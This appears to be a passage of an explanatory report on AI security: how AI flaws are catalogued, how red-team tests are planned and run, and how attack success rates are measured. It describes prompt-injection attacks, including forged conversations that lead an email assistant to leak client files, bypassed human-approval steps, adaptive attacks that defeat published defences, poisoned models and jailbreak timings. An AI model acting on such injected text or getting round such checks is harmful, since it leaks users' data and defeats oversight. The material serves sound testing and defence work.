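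The disagreement about jailbreaks is harder to fix, because the lists define the terms differently. Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompting attack" for any attack by the system's own user, including jailbreaks. OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The CIRCL note suggests that jailbreaking may have a different root cause. AI vendors accept reports of prompt injection far more often than reports of jailbreaks, so the definition could determine whether a company looks at a report at all. Companies' reporting forms also use their own incompatible taxonomies.

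A better label also helps get a report to the right team, but only if it names something that a team controls. From the label "privacy compromise", Microsoft can judge how serious EchoLeak is but not which team should fix it. "Improper output handling" indicates that the report should go to the engineers who decide which images a reply may load. They could block this route for leaking data without waiting for a better model. The model would still follow the hidden instructions, so the people who train it also need the report.

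### When a flaw in an AI system can get a CVE identifier

EchoLeak qualified for a CVE identifier without much difficulty. Copilot is a product with a known supplier, and the attack let a stranger read a company's files by emailing an employee, which would violate any security policy. Under the CVE Program's rules, other members should normally accept a supplier's decision that a vulnerability exists. The attack also evaded a Microsoft filter meant to catch injected instructions. This evasion alone would probably not have qualified, since the rules normally exclude ways around imperfect detection.

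A more recent case is even closer to an ordinary software flaw. GCVE lists CVE-2026-78379, a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's set of tools for building agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves code before the agent runs it. The record lists the tool at fault, the affected versions (those before 0.8.5) and advice to upgrade. The attack also broke a clear rule, because the product was supposed to ask a person first.

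If the bedtime story about the owl worked on chatbots from five companies, a cataloguer would struggle to say what is at fault. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* points out that the cause of an AI failure may lie in the model's weights, the dataset, the retrieval system, the logic for calling tools or the hosting configuration.

A CVE record doesn't have to name a faulty line of code, and the CVE rules recommend assigning an identifier whether or not a fix exists.

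It is harder to decide how many identifiers to assign when a weakness affects several models. The rules require a single identifier for products that share the vulnerable code, but each product should normally get its own if they don't share code or nobody is sure. Five separately trained models would therefore get five identifiers for one owl story. A hundred modified copies of a single open model might share one, though it isn't obvious that a model's weights count as code under the rules.

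A cataloguer could instead blame the underlying design. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security problems in language-model applications to the model receiving instructions and data through the same channel. The CVE rules require a single identifier for a flaw in a shared specification if there is no secure way to use that specification. But one identifier for "language models can't reliably tell instructions from data" would apply to almost every product that contains a language model, so a security team couldn't use it to tell a well-protected product from a poorly protected one.

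NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a similar point. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. The main exception is a model deliberately poisoned during training so that it misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger. The poisoned weights are a particular file, which anyone who has downloaded it can delete. The CVE rules also allow identifiers for products modified to make them malicious.

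The second test is stricter than the CVE rules. Microsoft's customers had nothing to install after EchoLeak, so the identifier did little to help them fix anything. The rules recommend disclosure and an identifier when people outside the supplier need to act or assess their risk, or when a vulnerability could cause significant harm. A severe jailbreak might meet the harm condition, but it would first have to count as a vulnerability, and most jailbreaks probably would not. Under the rules, a vulnerability must have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access, and a chatbot that writes a forbidden paragraph usually doesn't give the attacker access to anything. Whether the chatbot's content policy is also a "security policy" is a matter of interpretation.

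The CVE Program has been slow to decide which AI flaws are in its scope. The August minutes of the CVE Board (2024) mention a published blog post on AI, meant to start a series on what was in and out of scope. By December, the program's AI working group had written a survey to find out what was "CVE-able" in AI. In October 2025, the group had a draft playbook that covered prompt injection and bugs in loading model files, and CVE Program minutes record a discussion of whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post.

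Individual cases depend on judgement, and the rules favour inclusion. A member that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier so that people can at least discuss the issue. A supplier has the right to decide first, but if it declines to assign an identifier for a publicly disclosed flaw, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a more senior organisation in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists. OpenAI's policy of excluding jailbreaks therefore doesn't necessarily determine whether a published jailbreak of an OpenAI model gets an identifier.

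### Extending CVE or building a separate catalogue

The case for extending CVE is mostly practical. Security teams already track CVE identifiers, and suppliers already have people who assign them. A new catalogue would have to build all this itself. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that poisoning and evasion attacks fall outside the traditional taxonomies, and calls for connecting the existing system for sharing vulnerability information with the newer efforts to catalogue AI risks. A company that tracks its risks by CVE number may never hear of a dangerous weakness that has no identifier.

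Finding the AI flaws already in CVE takes some work. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI. Extending CVE would therefore also require better labels for AI records.

The best-known separate catalogue is AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, an open project run by volunteers. AVID covers ethical and performance problems as well as security, so it can record a biased hiring model that nobody attacked. It also distinguishes general failure modes from reports of particular examples. For the owl story, one entry could describe the trick and five reports could give the evidence for five models, which avoids having to choose between five unrelated identifiers and one that covers everything. However, suppliers have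 no duty to contribute to AVID, and few security teams check it.

These proposals conflict less than they appear to. CVE works well for flaws in products. Extending it to every tendency of every model would add many records that nobody can act on, and NIST already no longer adds details to every existing record. A tendency that many models share fits better in a catalogue like AVID, with links to the CVE records of products in which it has caused a breach. EchoLeak would appear in both, in CVE as a repaired flaw in Copilot and in the catalogue as evidence of a problem that remains. Severe jailbreaks of a single model are harder to place, because they are too specific for a list of general tendencies and don't clearly meet the CVE definition.

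### What the lists miss

Every catalogue lags behind the attackers. ATLAS had 66 techniques in October 2025 and 84 in November, according to Vectra AI, so a tester who had tried every technique on the October list would have covered at most 79% of the November one. Cunningham and Dotter say that ATLAS now publishes updates monthly, which shortens the delay but also makes "we tested against ATLAS" almost meaningless unless the tester gives the version.

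Short lists also hide a lot of variety. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests for AI agents by extracting over 300 categories of risk from more than 60 security policies in 14 fields of work. They then wrote more than 4,000 malicious goals to match. OWASP's list for agents has ten entries. It can reasonably be shorter because it lists kinds of mistakes, and one kind of mistake can lead to many kinds of harm. But a tester who tries one attack for each OWASP entry has sampled a tiny part of what could go wrong.

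Other failures fall outside a list because of how its makers defined the subject. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that involve no adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, from the NIST taxonomy, and say that their terminology isn't exhaustive. If the shop's assistant tells a customer to mix two dangerous cleaning products, the taxonomy doesn't cover it. Neither does ATLAS, which describes attackers' tactics. OWASP has an entry for misinformation, which fits reasonably well.

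The pupil who eliminates the wrong quiz options does have an adversary's intentions, and NIST's "misuse enablement" covers the goal. The method is harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that split up sensitive words and attacks that build up over several turns, but in this case none of the replies contains the answer. Broad headings based on goals can accommodate a new attack much more easily than lists of techniques can, but they are less useful to a tester, because a heading like "misuse enablement" identifies the concern without suggesting which attacks to try.

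A tester can use a list as a minimum and still leave time for unscripted attempts. The report should give the version of the list, the entries the tester skipped, and a plain description of anything that fits no entry. The description matters more than the label because the list's maintainers will need it to write the next entry.

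## How a red-team test is run

Testers working from the same list of weaknesses can run very different tests. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed published exercises and found no agreement on what a red-team test should cover, how testers should organise it or how to assess the result. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) summarises the paper's advice as defining a goal, tying it to a practical threat model, and planning how to report, disclose and fix any problems found. None of the 99 papers on AI red teams that Sinha and colleagues discuss described a planning stage before the attack began.

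Cybersecurity teams already have a procedure for red-team tests, and most of it works for AI with a few additions. Suppose an accountancy firm is about to give its staff an email assistant that reads and summarises incoming messages, searches the firm's client files and can send replies. Anyone can give the assistant text to read by sending an email. The firm hires two testers.

### Agreeing what to test

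The testers and the firm start by writing rules of engagement, a document that sets the scope, threat model, limits and legal position. According to Sinha and colleagues, the firm should state which outcomes and attackers it cares about, give good-faith testers reasonable legal protection, and let them publish after a grace period. The testers should keep to the agreed threat model and limits, and report what they find in the agreed way. For an open-ended system, the document also supplies some of the missing specification.

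The most important step is to settle which policy a successful attack would violate. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) suggests asking the people behind a system what they absolutely cannot allow it to do, as well as what they want from it. The firm might answer that client data must never leave the firm unless a member of staff has approved it. The testers write down that policy and who agreed to it, because otherwise someone will later argue that a finding isn't a violation.

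The firm then defines the threat model. It is worried about a stranger who knows one employee's email address, can send as many emails as they like, and has no account or inside knowledge. The attack would be an indirect prompt injection, with an employee as the victim. The firm could also test for attacks by its own staff, but it should report those results separately, as Chen and colleagues do, because a defence against strangers may not stop a dishonest employee.

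A threat model should also cover the attacker's alternatives. Sinha and colleagues repeat the criticism that jailbreak researchers often ignore easier ways to get the same result, such as finding the forbidden text with a web search. If a stranger could get the client file by phoning the firm's receptionist, the firm may need to fix that before it fixes the assistant.

The testers then record what they are testing: the model version, the firm's instructions to it, the connected tools, the active filters and the dates. They also record their own access, since they might see only what an attacker would see, or they might have logs showing which files the assistant opened and which filter stopped it. They should work on a copy that contains invented clients, so that a successful attack leaks no real data. Building such a copy can take a lot of work. Chen and colleagues built more than 50 simulated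 environments, including imitations of Google Workspace, PayPal and Slack, and testers can reset each one to any saved state.

All this can look like paperwork, but it largely determines what the testers find.

| | Vague scope | Precise scope |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Try to break the assistant and report anything harmful | Using only emails from outside, get client data to an outside address without staff approval |
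| What the testers probably do | Type odd requests into the assistant, as if they were staff | Send emails, then ask for ordinary summaries as an employee would |
| Likely findings | A rude poem, an invented tax deadline, perhaps one leaked file | Which kinds of email cause a leak, and how often |
| Likely misses | Most of what a stranger could do | Invented deadlines, misuse by staff, attacks through other channels |
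| What the firm can do next | Debate whether the poem matters | Change how the assistant sends files, then rerun the same emails |

The vague test can catch failures that the precise test would miss, such as an invented tax deadline, which could cost clients more than a leaked file would. When the firm sets a precise scope, it is guessing which failure matters most. It can reduce the risk of guessing wrong by reserving, say, a tenth of the testers' time for anything they find suspicious and reporting those findings separately.

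### The search

The choice of testers depends on the harm. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting chemists or virologists when testing whether a system gives help with weapons, and psychologists or sociologists for psychological and social harms. The accountancy firm needs someone who knows email attacks and an accountant, who can tell which documents are sensitive and what a believable client message looks like.

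Expertise has limits. Ren and colleagues interviewed one person who had worked with psychologists on a therapy chatbot. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but they often confused or annoyed people when a chatbot sent them. Another interviewee said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to base their attacks on that knowledge and become less creative. The test report should therefore state the testers' backgrounds and any part they had in building the system.

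The testers can search by hand, recruit a crowd, run a program, or combine these. A crowd brings variety but usually little skill, and Ren and colleagues cite research in which ready-made prompt templates helped non-experts perform better. Sinha and colleagues point out that cyber teams run automatic tools first to clear away the easy weaknesses, because real attackers start with those too. The testers should log every attempt, including the failures, so that people can later tell how many emails it took to cause a leak.

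Someone also has to decide when to stop the test. The table of duties in Sinha and colleagues' paper covers scope, threats, legal protection and disclosure, but it has no stopping rule. A test that ends at the first successful attack proves that one weakness exists but doesn't reveal any others. The testers could instead continue until they run out of ideas, which is honest, but nobody could reproduce that stopping point.

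A better rule fixes the total hours and a minimum number of tries for each kind of attack, and the testers stop when they have reached both. The minimum matters because the assistant's behaviour is partly random. If an attack works one time in fifty and each try is independent, a tester who tries it 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it work. After 150 tries, that chance falls to about 5%. The testers should write the rule down before they begin, so they can't stop whenever the results look convenient.

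### Confirming, reporting and retesting

Suppose the assistant ignores a plain instruction in an email to send a client's file, but sends it once when the email contains a fake earlier conversation in which the employee seems to have agreed. Chen and colleagues include this kind of attack in their examples. Because this has happened only once, the testers try to confirm it by resetting the copy and sending the same email again, perhaps 20 times. A colleague who wasn't involved also repeats the exercise. Suppose the file goes out 7 times in 20.

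Testers should measure an attack's success by counting the files that left the system rather than the worrying replies. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with two common toolkits frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. A tester who read only the final message would have marked these attacks as failures.

The report then sets out the policy, the threat model, the version, the access, the effort spent and each finding with its count. It should also list what the testers didn't try. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a page from Canada's innovation department, adds that evaluators should state which risks they are testing for and whether the test represents a typical, specialist or malicious user. Under the cyber approach, the testers must demonstrate the flaw and argue fairly for its importance, and the host must work with them on a remedy.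 The accountants' report would describe both the specific email and the broader weakness that the assistant can't tell a real approval from a forged one.

Suppose the firm responds by making the assistant ask the employee before it sends any file outside the firm. The testers then rerun the original emails. If an attack used to work 7 times in 20, then 20 failed attempts in a row are strong evidence of a change, because the chance of that happening by luck is about 1 in 5,500. But if it used to work only once in 20, there is a 36% chance of 20 failed attempts in a row even if the fix did nothing. Testers therefore need many more retests for attacks that rarely work than for those that often do.

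Retesting with only the original emails is not enough, because the developer has seen them and may have blocked only those. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, keeps a private set of tasks and checks whether a model performs differently on them than on the tasks SecureBio has shared. The firm's testers could likewise hold back a few variants of the forged conversation for the retest.

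Testers should also give the assistant ordinary work, because the fix might cause new problems, and Majumdar and colleagues say that organisations must check for these. An employee who gets 60 approval requests a day will probably stop reading them, and the forged conversation will then succeed because the employee approves the request without reading it. A change of model or a newly connected calendar would be a reason to repeat the test.

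### People and programs

Automated red teaming normally uses three models. An attacker model writes the inputs, the target is the system under test, and a judge model decides whether each response is a failure. The attacker can read the responses and revise its next attempt. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) reports that older models often make better attackers because they are less likely to refuse to write harmful prompts, and that judges should be as capable as possible.

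Srivastava and colleagues, who work at the IT company Infosys, searched five academic databases for open-access papers in English from 2022 to 2025 and kept the top 4,340 records. They could not include the preprint server where most such work appears, although many of the papers they discuss in detail are preprints. Their review is a broad summary of what researchers report, but much weaker evidence about which methods work best.

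Programs can write far more test prompts than people can. JailBench, a Chinese-language test, used a program to turn 540 harmful requests into 10,800 disguised versions, which got past models' safeguards more often than earlier Chinese tests did. Programs can also do work that people find tedious, such as rewording a request throughout a long conversation or splitting its meaning between a picture and a caption. Srivastava and colleagues report that both kinds of attack expose failures that single text prompts miss.

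Programs are worse at noticing things that nobody told them to look for. An attacker model pursues the goal it is given, and a judge can only count failures it recognises. Srivastava and colleagues add that safeguards work best in English because most training data is in English, and that automated attackers built on similar models inherit the same bias. Running more of these attackers doesn't correct the bias.

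Human testers can notice problems that automated tools tend to miss, such as a subtly misleading summary from the email assistant or a harmless-looking file that would embarrass a client. But they are slow, get tired, and can't check languages they don't speak. Ren and colleagues asked 15 red teamers about automated tools. Eleven had high hopes for them but didn't rely on the existing ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One tester combined manual and automated work by using ChatGPT to rewrite a few good pieces of misinformation into many variants.

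Microsoft's experience suggests combining automated and human testing. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew eight lessons from red teaming 100 of the company's generative AI products. Srivastava and colleagues summarise these lessons as showing that automation increased coverage, human oversight remained indispensable, and red teaming differed from benchmarking. The experience is extensive, but these are a company's reflections on its own work, without a comparison between methods.

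Srivastava and colleagues recommend relying mainly on automated tools and saving human experts for complex or novel attacks. This seems right for the email assistant, because a program can check whether a file left the firm. It is less convincing for a therapy chatbot, where most of the effort goes into recognising the failure. Automated testing can also require a lot of human labour. Chen and colleagues' attacking agent works out how to attack a target on its own, using a library of over 200 strategies, but the platform and its tests took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus $120,000 in model usage. People also reviewed the attacks afterwards.

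### Red teams at work

A good protocol won't help if nobody wants the results. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work at technology companies, at universities or on government projects. They recruited the first participants through social networks, then asked them for referrals. More than half had under a year's experience. The study can't show how common any problem is, but it gives a rare view of how red teaming goes wrong in practice.

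Eleven participants said that red teaming started only after the software had been built, and four said that it sometimes started just before release. By then, a serious finding causes delay. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the team should let the defenders win. Another team broke into a weather-prediction product through a back door and paused the sensors linked to its AI system. The defenders could not repair the flaw, and the managers, who had at first enjoyed the team's fake disaster reports, became furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks.

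Other teams had a precise but poor scope. A risk expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. This test is easy to run and repeat, but it can only find forbidden words. One engineer said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in the industry, since regulators would go after the least compliant.

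The teams were also small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to testers who spent their days looking at violent or sexual output, although Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting such exposure and providing recovery services. Testers with little standing and no support will find it hard to insist on delaying a release.

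Ren and colleagues want companies to start red teaming earlier and to study the people who will use the product. Earlier testing would make fixes cheaper and therefore easier to accept. Managers would still have an interest in the test finding no problems, which is one reason to bring in outsiders.

### What should a red team cover?

Sinha and colleagues think that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. They argue mainly that attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness lies in the model or in the software around it. A team that tests only the model will miss a badly protected file server, just as testing the server alone will miss a forged email conversation. Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system, while sensible controls can make a system safe even if its components are not. They see little sense in reinventing the rules of engagement,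 tools and culture of disclosure that the cyber profession already has.

They argue that AI systems have the same kinds of vulnerabilities as conventional software, even if the systems themselves differ in kind. This is their response to the view that AI is different enough to need its own disclosure centres and bug-bounty schemes, and that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

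Majumdar and colleagues agree that testers concentrate too much on prompting models, but they want a much wider remedy. They trace red teaming back to military war games, in which a team played the enemy to challenge a plan. In their view, a red team should question a project at seven stages of its life, including conception, design, data, maintenance and retirement. They call this macro-level red teaming and treat attacks on the model itself as the micro level. A third, "meta" level covers problems that arise when models, people and organisations interact.

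At the accountancy firm, a macro-level team would ask whether the assistant needs to send emails at all, whether staff will come to trust the summaries and stop reading the messages, and what happens to the stored emails when the firm replaces the product. The first question may matter more than everything the two testers find, because an assistant that can't send anything is much harder to use for stealing files.

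This kind of review has no natural end. A team can't determine whether a project is wise by counting successes, or rerun that question like a test after a fix. The review also overlaps with ordinary risk management. Majumdar and colleagues concede that it would need organisational changes and that cybersecurity practices may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically. Both papers argue for a position, and neither tests its proposal on a real product.

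The cyber version is the better starting point for a technical standard, because two teams can follow the same rules and compare results. But someone has to choose a good policy and threat model before those rules can be applied. The broad review that Majumdar and colleagues describe fits at this earlier stage, to decide what to test. The two approaches overlap, since Sinha and colleagues also include social and psychological harms among the risks of AI, and Majumdar and colleagues also want rules of engagement and standard reports.

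### Outside testers and AEF-1

Most evidence about the safety of AI models comes from the companies that make them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes safety claims for still resting entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that the companies select. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, accepts in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can add independence and expertise where appropriate.

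An outsider with poor access may still learn less than an insider with a conflict of interest. Srivastava and colleagues describe research on several defences against which almost no attacks had succeeded in fixed tests. Attackers who adapted to each defence's design then got past them more than 90% of the time. A tester who can't find out how a defence works, or who has only a day to study it, could easily report a result like that of the fixed tests.

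What testers can learn also depends on which version of the model they can access. SecureBio asks developers for two versions. One is as close as possible to the planned product, which lets testers see how well the safeguards hold. The other has no safety filters or safety training, which lets them see what an attacker could get from the model if the safeguards failed. A report that doesn't say which version the testers had is very hard to interpret.

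On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a standard for such arrangements called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, founded the forum and chairs it, according to the lab's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND and SecureBio among the other founding members and notes that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard.

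AEF-1 governs the relationship between evaluator and developer and leaves the choice of attacks to the evaluator. SecureBio, which helped to write it, explains how it meets the main requirements:

- *Access and resources.* SecureBio discloses which versions of the model it had, and says so publicly if its access was too limited to support a judgement.
- *Conflicts of interest.* It may accept money to cover the cost of a test, but never money that depends on the result. It discloses its funding and lets no developer control its work.
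- *Autonomy.* It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information.
- *Transparency.* It publishes the results, along with the tools and settings behind them.
- *Sensitive information.* It withholds dangerous details and states whether the omissions affect its conclusions. Developers can't remove a result because it is unfavourable.

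The standard also requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find, as Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* notes.

These conditions would have helped some of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed. A manager can't easily order an outside team to let the defenders win if that team controls its own report. The conditions fit other arrangements less well. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to a range of evaluation projects and found that it fit some imperfectly, because the standard is meant for third parties testing a developer's system. The accountancy firm is in a similar position, since it bought its assistant and may be unable to give its testers access to the underlying model.

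The sharpest criticism concerns independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through donors and through staff who move between the two. A follow-up post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), objects that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

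Stricter rules could close most of these gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum has already proposed some for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, says that AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them.

Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is harder to answer. An evaluator who wants to test a company's next model needs that company's permission, and may soften a report on the current one to get it. Disclosure doesn't help much, because every evaluator who depends on voluntary access has the same incentive. To remove that incentive, someone other than the developer would have to decide who gets access.

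## How test results are measured

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of targets attacked, that count as successful under a stated judging rule. The accountancy firm's testers got a client's file out of the email assistant in 7 of 20 attempts, so they would report a rate of 35%. The rate depends on what the testers divide by, which targets they choose, and who or what judges the replies.

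The success rate of attacks depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Gray Swan, a company that offers prizes for breaking AI models, ran a contest in November 2026. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8% per message. The rate per participant was 26%, since 1,179 people managed at least one break. The rate per ranked model was 100%, since even the most resistant model failed on 0.3% of messages.

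Jailbreak tests usually use harmful requests as targets, and some are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose an attack gets answers to 90% of requests for insults and 10% of requests for help with weapons. Its success rate will be 50% on a test with equal numbers of each and 18% on a test with nine weapons requests for every insult request, and both figures are correct.

### Repeated attempts

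Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance. A program that sends one message a second can make 1,000 attempts in about 17 minutes. A 0.1% success rate may therefore be acceptable when the result is a rude reply from a chatbot, but much too high when an assistant could leak a client's file.

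Even when every attack in a test fails, the probability p that an attack succeeds may be above zero. If n independent attempts all fail, the usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. After 300 failed attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

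Both calculations assume that p stays the same and that attempts don't influence one another. These assumptions are reasonable when a tester resends an identical email to a freshly reset assistant, but not when the attacker learns from each reply, because p then rises during the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained to attack a defence called Data Sentinel. The program's first attempts all failed. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, then quickly refined them into a reliable attack. A tester who had stopped early and applied the 3/n rule would have calculated a low upper bound on p and missed its later rise.

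The formula can also exaggerate the danger. If a filter always gives the same result for the same message, resending a blocked message will never get it through. Or suppose an attack has a 2% chance of working per attempt on half the requests and no chance on the other half. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts that almost every request will be answered within 1,000 attempts, but half never will be.

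### Mistakes by the judge

Suppose an attack works 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of true successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures as successes. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 succeed and the judge catches 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 failures. The testers therefore report 288 successes, or 2.9%, which is almost three times the true rate. More than two-thirds of the reported successes are false alarms.

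Testers who know the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the correction gives (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 1%. When successes are rare, though, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the result a lot. If the testers estimated the false-alarm rate at 2.5% instead of 2%, they would calculate a true rate of 0.4%. It is safer for a person to read all 288 flagged replies, which is far less work than reading 10,000.

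Judges' error rates differ widely. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) compared five candidate judges on 921 items with known labels. The last column below applies each judge's error rates to a hypothetical model that gives an unsafe reply 20% of the time.

| Candidate judge | Unsafe replies missed | Safe replies wrongly flagged | Reported unsafe rate if the true rate is 20% |
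|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 29.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 4% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 78% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 23% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 27% |

Goel and colleagues chose judge 1 because they considered missing an unsafe reply worse than raising a false alarm. Judge 4 comes closest to the true rate in this example, but only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, which they wouldn't do at most other true rates.

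### A fixed test set

Goel and colleagues needed the judge for version 0.5 of the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, a draft that MLCommons released in October 2025. They sent 1,200 plain prompts, covering 12 categories of harm, to 39 text models with downloadable weights. They then rewrote each prompt with each of their jailbreak tactics, such as role play or translation, sent those versions too, and used the same judge to mark every reply.

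On average, the models gave safe replies to 79.89% of the plain prompts and 60.07% of the disguised ones. Goel and colleagues call the difference the resilience gap. All 39 models did worse on the disguised prompts, and 35 fell by at least one of the benchmark's five grades. The gap was similar for most kinds of harm but only about 6 points for sexual content, where the models did badly even on the plain prompts.

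Part of the 20-point gap between the scores on plain and disguised prompts may come from the judge and not from the models. Measuring a gap is a sensible design because a consistently harsh judge would lower both scores, but this judge seems to be harsher on disguised prompts. Goel and colleagues measured its 29.7% false-alarm rate using disguised prompts. If the rate were the same on plain prompts, the judge would flag at least 29.7% of the replies to them, even from a perfectly safe model. It flagged only 20.11%, so it presumably makes fewer false alarms on plain prompts.

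The result also depends heavily on the choice of tactics. Two tactics greatly reduced the average safety score, while another had almost no effect. Because the benchmark gives every tactic equal weight, adding weak tactics makes every model look more resistant. If one tactic in ten works on 80% of requests and the others never work, the average success rate is 8%, but an attacker would use the one that works. Goel and colleagues accept this limit and say their grades do not assess risk, because an attacker needs only one success.

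A developer can check whether an update has made a model worse by running a fixed set of test prompts before and after it. Fixed tests are much less useful for deciding whether a defence works, because that requires an adaptive attack.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of the prompt-injection defences, they used a program that searched for attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI assistants. The program could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.

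The table shows some of the results. Apart from the last row, the assistant used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the assistant) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
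| None, with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 72% |

The fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini even with no defence, so the same result with PIGuard or MELON is poor evidence that either defence works. The adaptive search shows that PIGuard did provide some protection, but PIGuard also stopped the assistant from doing almost half of its ordinary work.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search program both attacked 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on every one, while the program succeeded on 69%. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the program beat the other two.

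The success rate per submission partly reflects how a contest rewards its participants. Against MELON, with one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of submissions worked. In another challenge, 9.3% of submissions worked against an undefended model and 23.8% worked when it had a filter called PromptGuard. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. Shorter attacks earned more points, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting, and different people may have attempted each challenge.

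Adaptive attacks also make the judge less reliable. The correction for judge error assumes a stable error rate, but a program that optimises for a high score will search for the judge's mistakes as well as the defence's. In one experiment, the program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. This exploited a known tendency of language models, so the higher score was little evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked every successful attack by hand.

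The attackers in the paper had generous conditions, including plenty of computing power and, for the filters, access to the filter's confidence scores. The paper also leaves out defences that plan an assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack could not succeed in most of the paper's scenarios. These defences limit what the assistant can do, but their omission means the paper does not prove that every defence fails. The paper also deliberately does not address how hard each defence was to break.

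### Hours and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how hard a model is to jailbreak by how long its own team needs to find a universal jailbreak, one technique that works across many harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes two models released six months apart. The team broke the older one in about 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public, and the newer one in over 7 hours. On a single model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours and one for other kinds of harm took about 10 minutes. Times also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

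Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate filters, and not to models becoming more intelligent. The team had still broken every model it tested.

A time in hours is easier to understand than a success rate, and it accounts for attackers who learn. But Davies calls the measure "pretty rough", and one reason is that it depends on the testers as well as the model. A team with a good stock of earlier attacks will be faster. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that AISI developed a powerful new automated method in February 2026 and found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours that April. The difference between those six hours and the seven in Davies's talk is almost no evidence about whether safeguards got weaker, because the attackers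 had improved in the meantime. Testers should also report how many people worked on the attack, and whether the time given is elapsed time or working hours.

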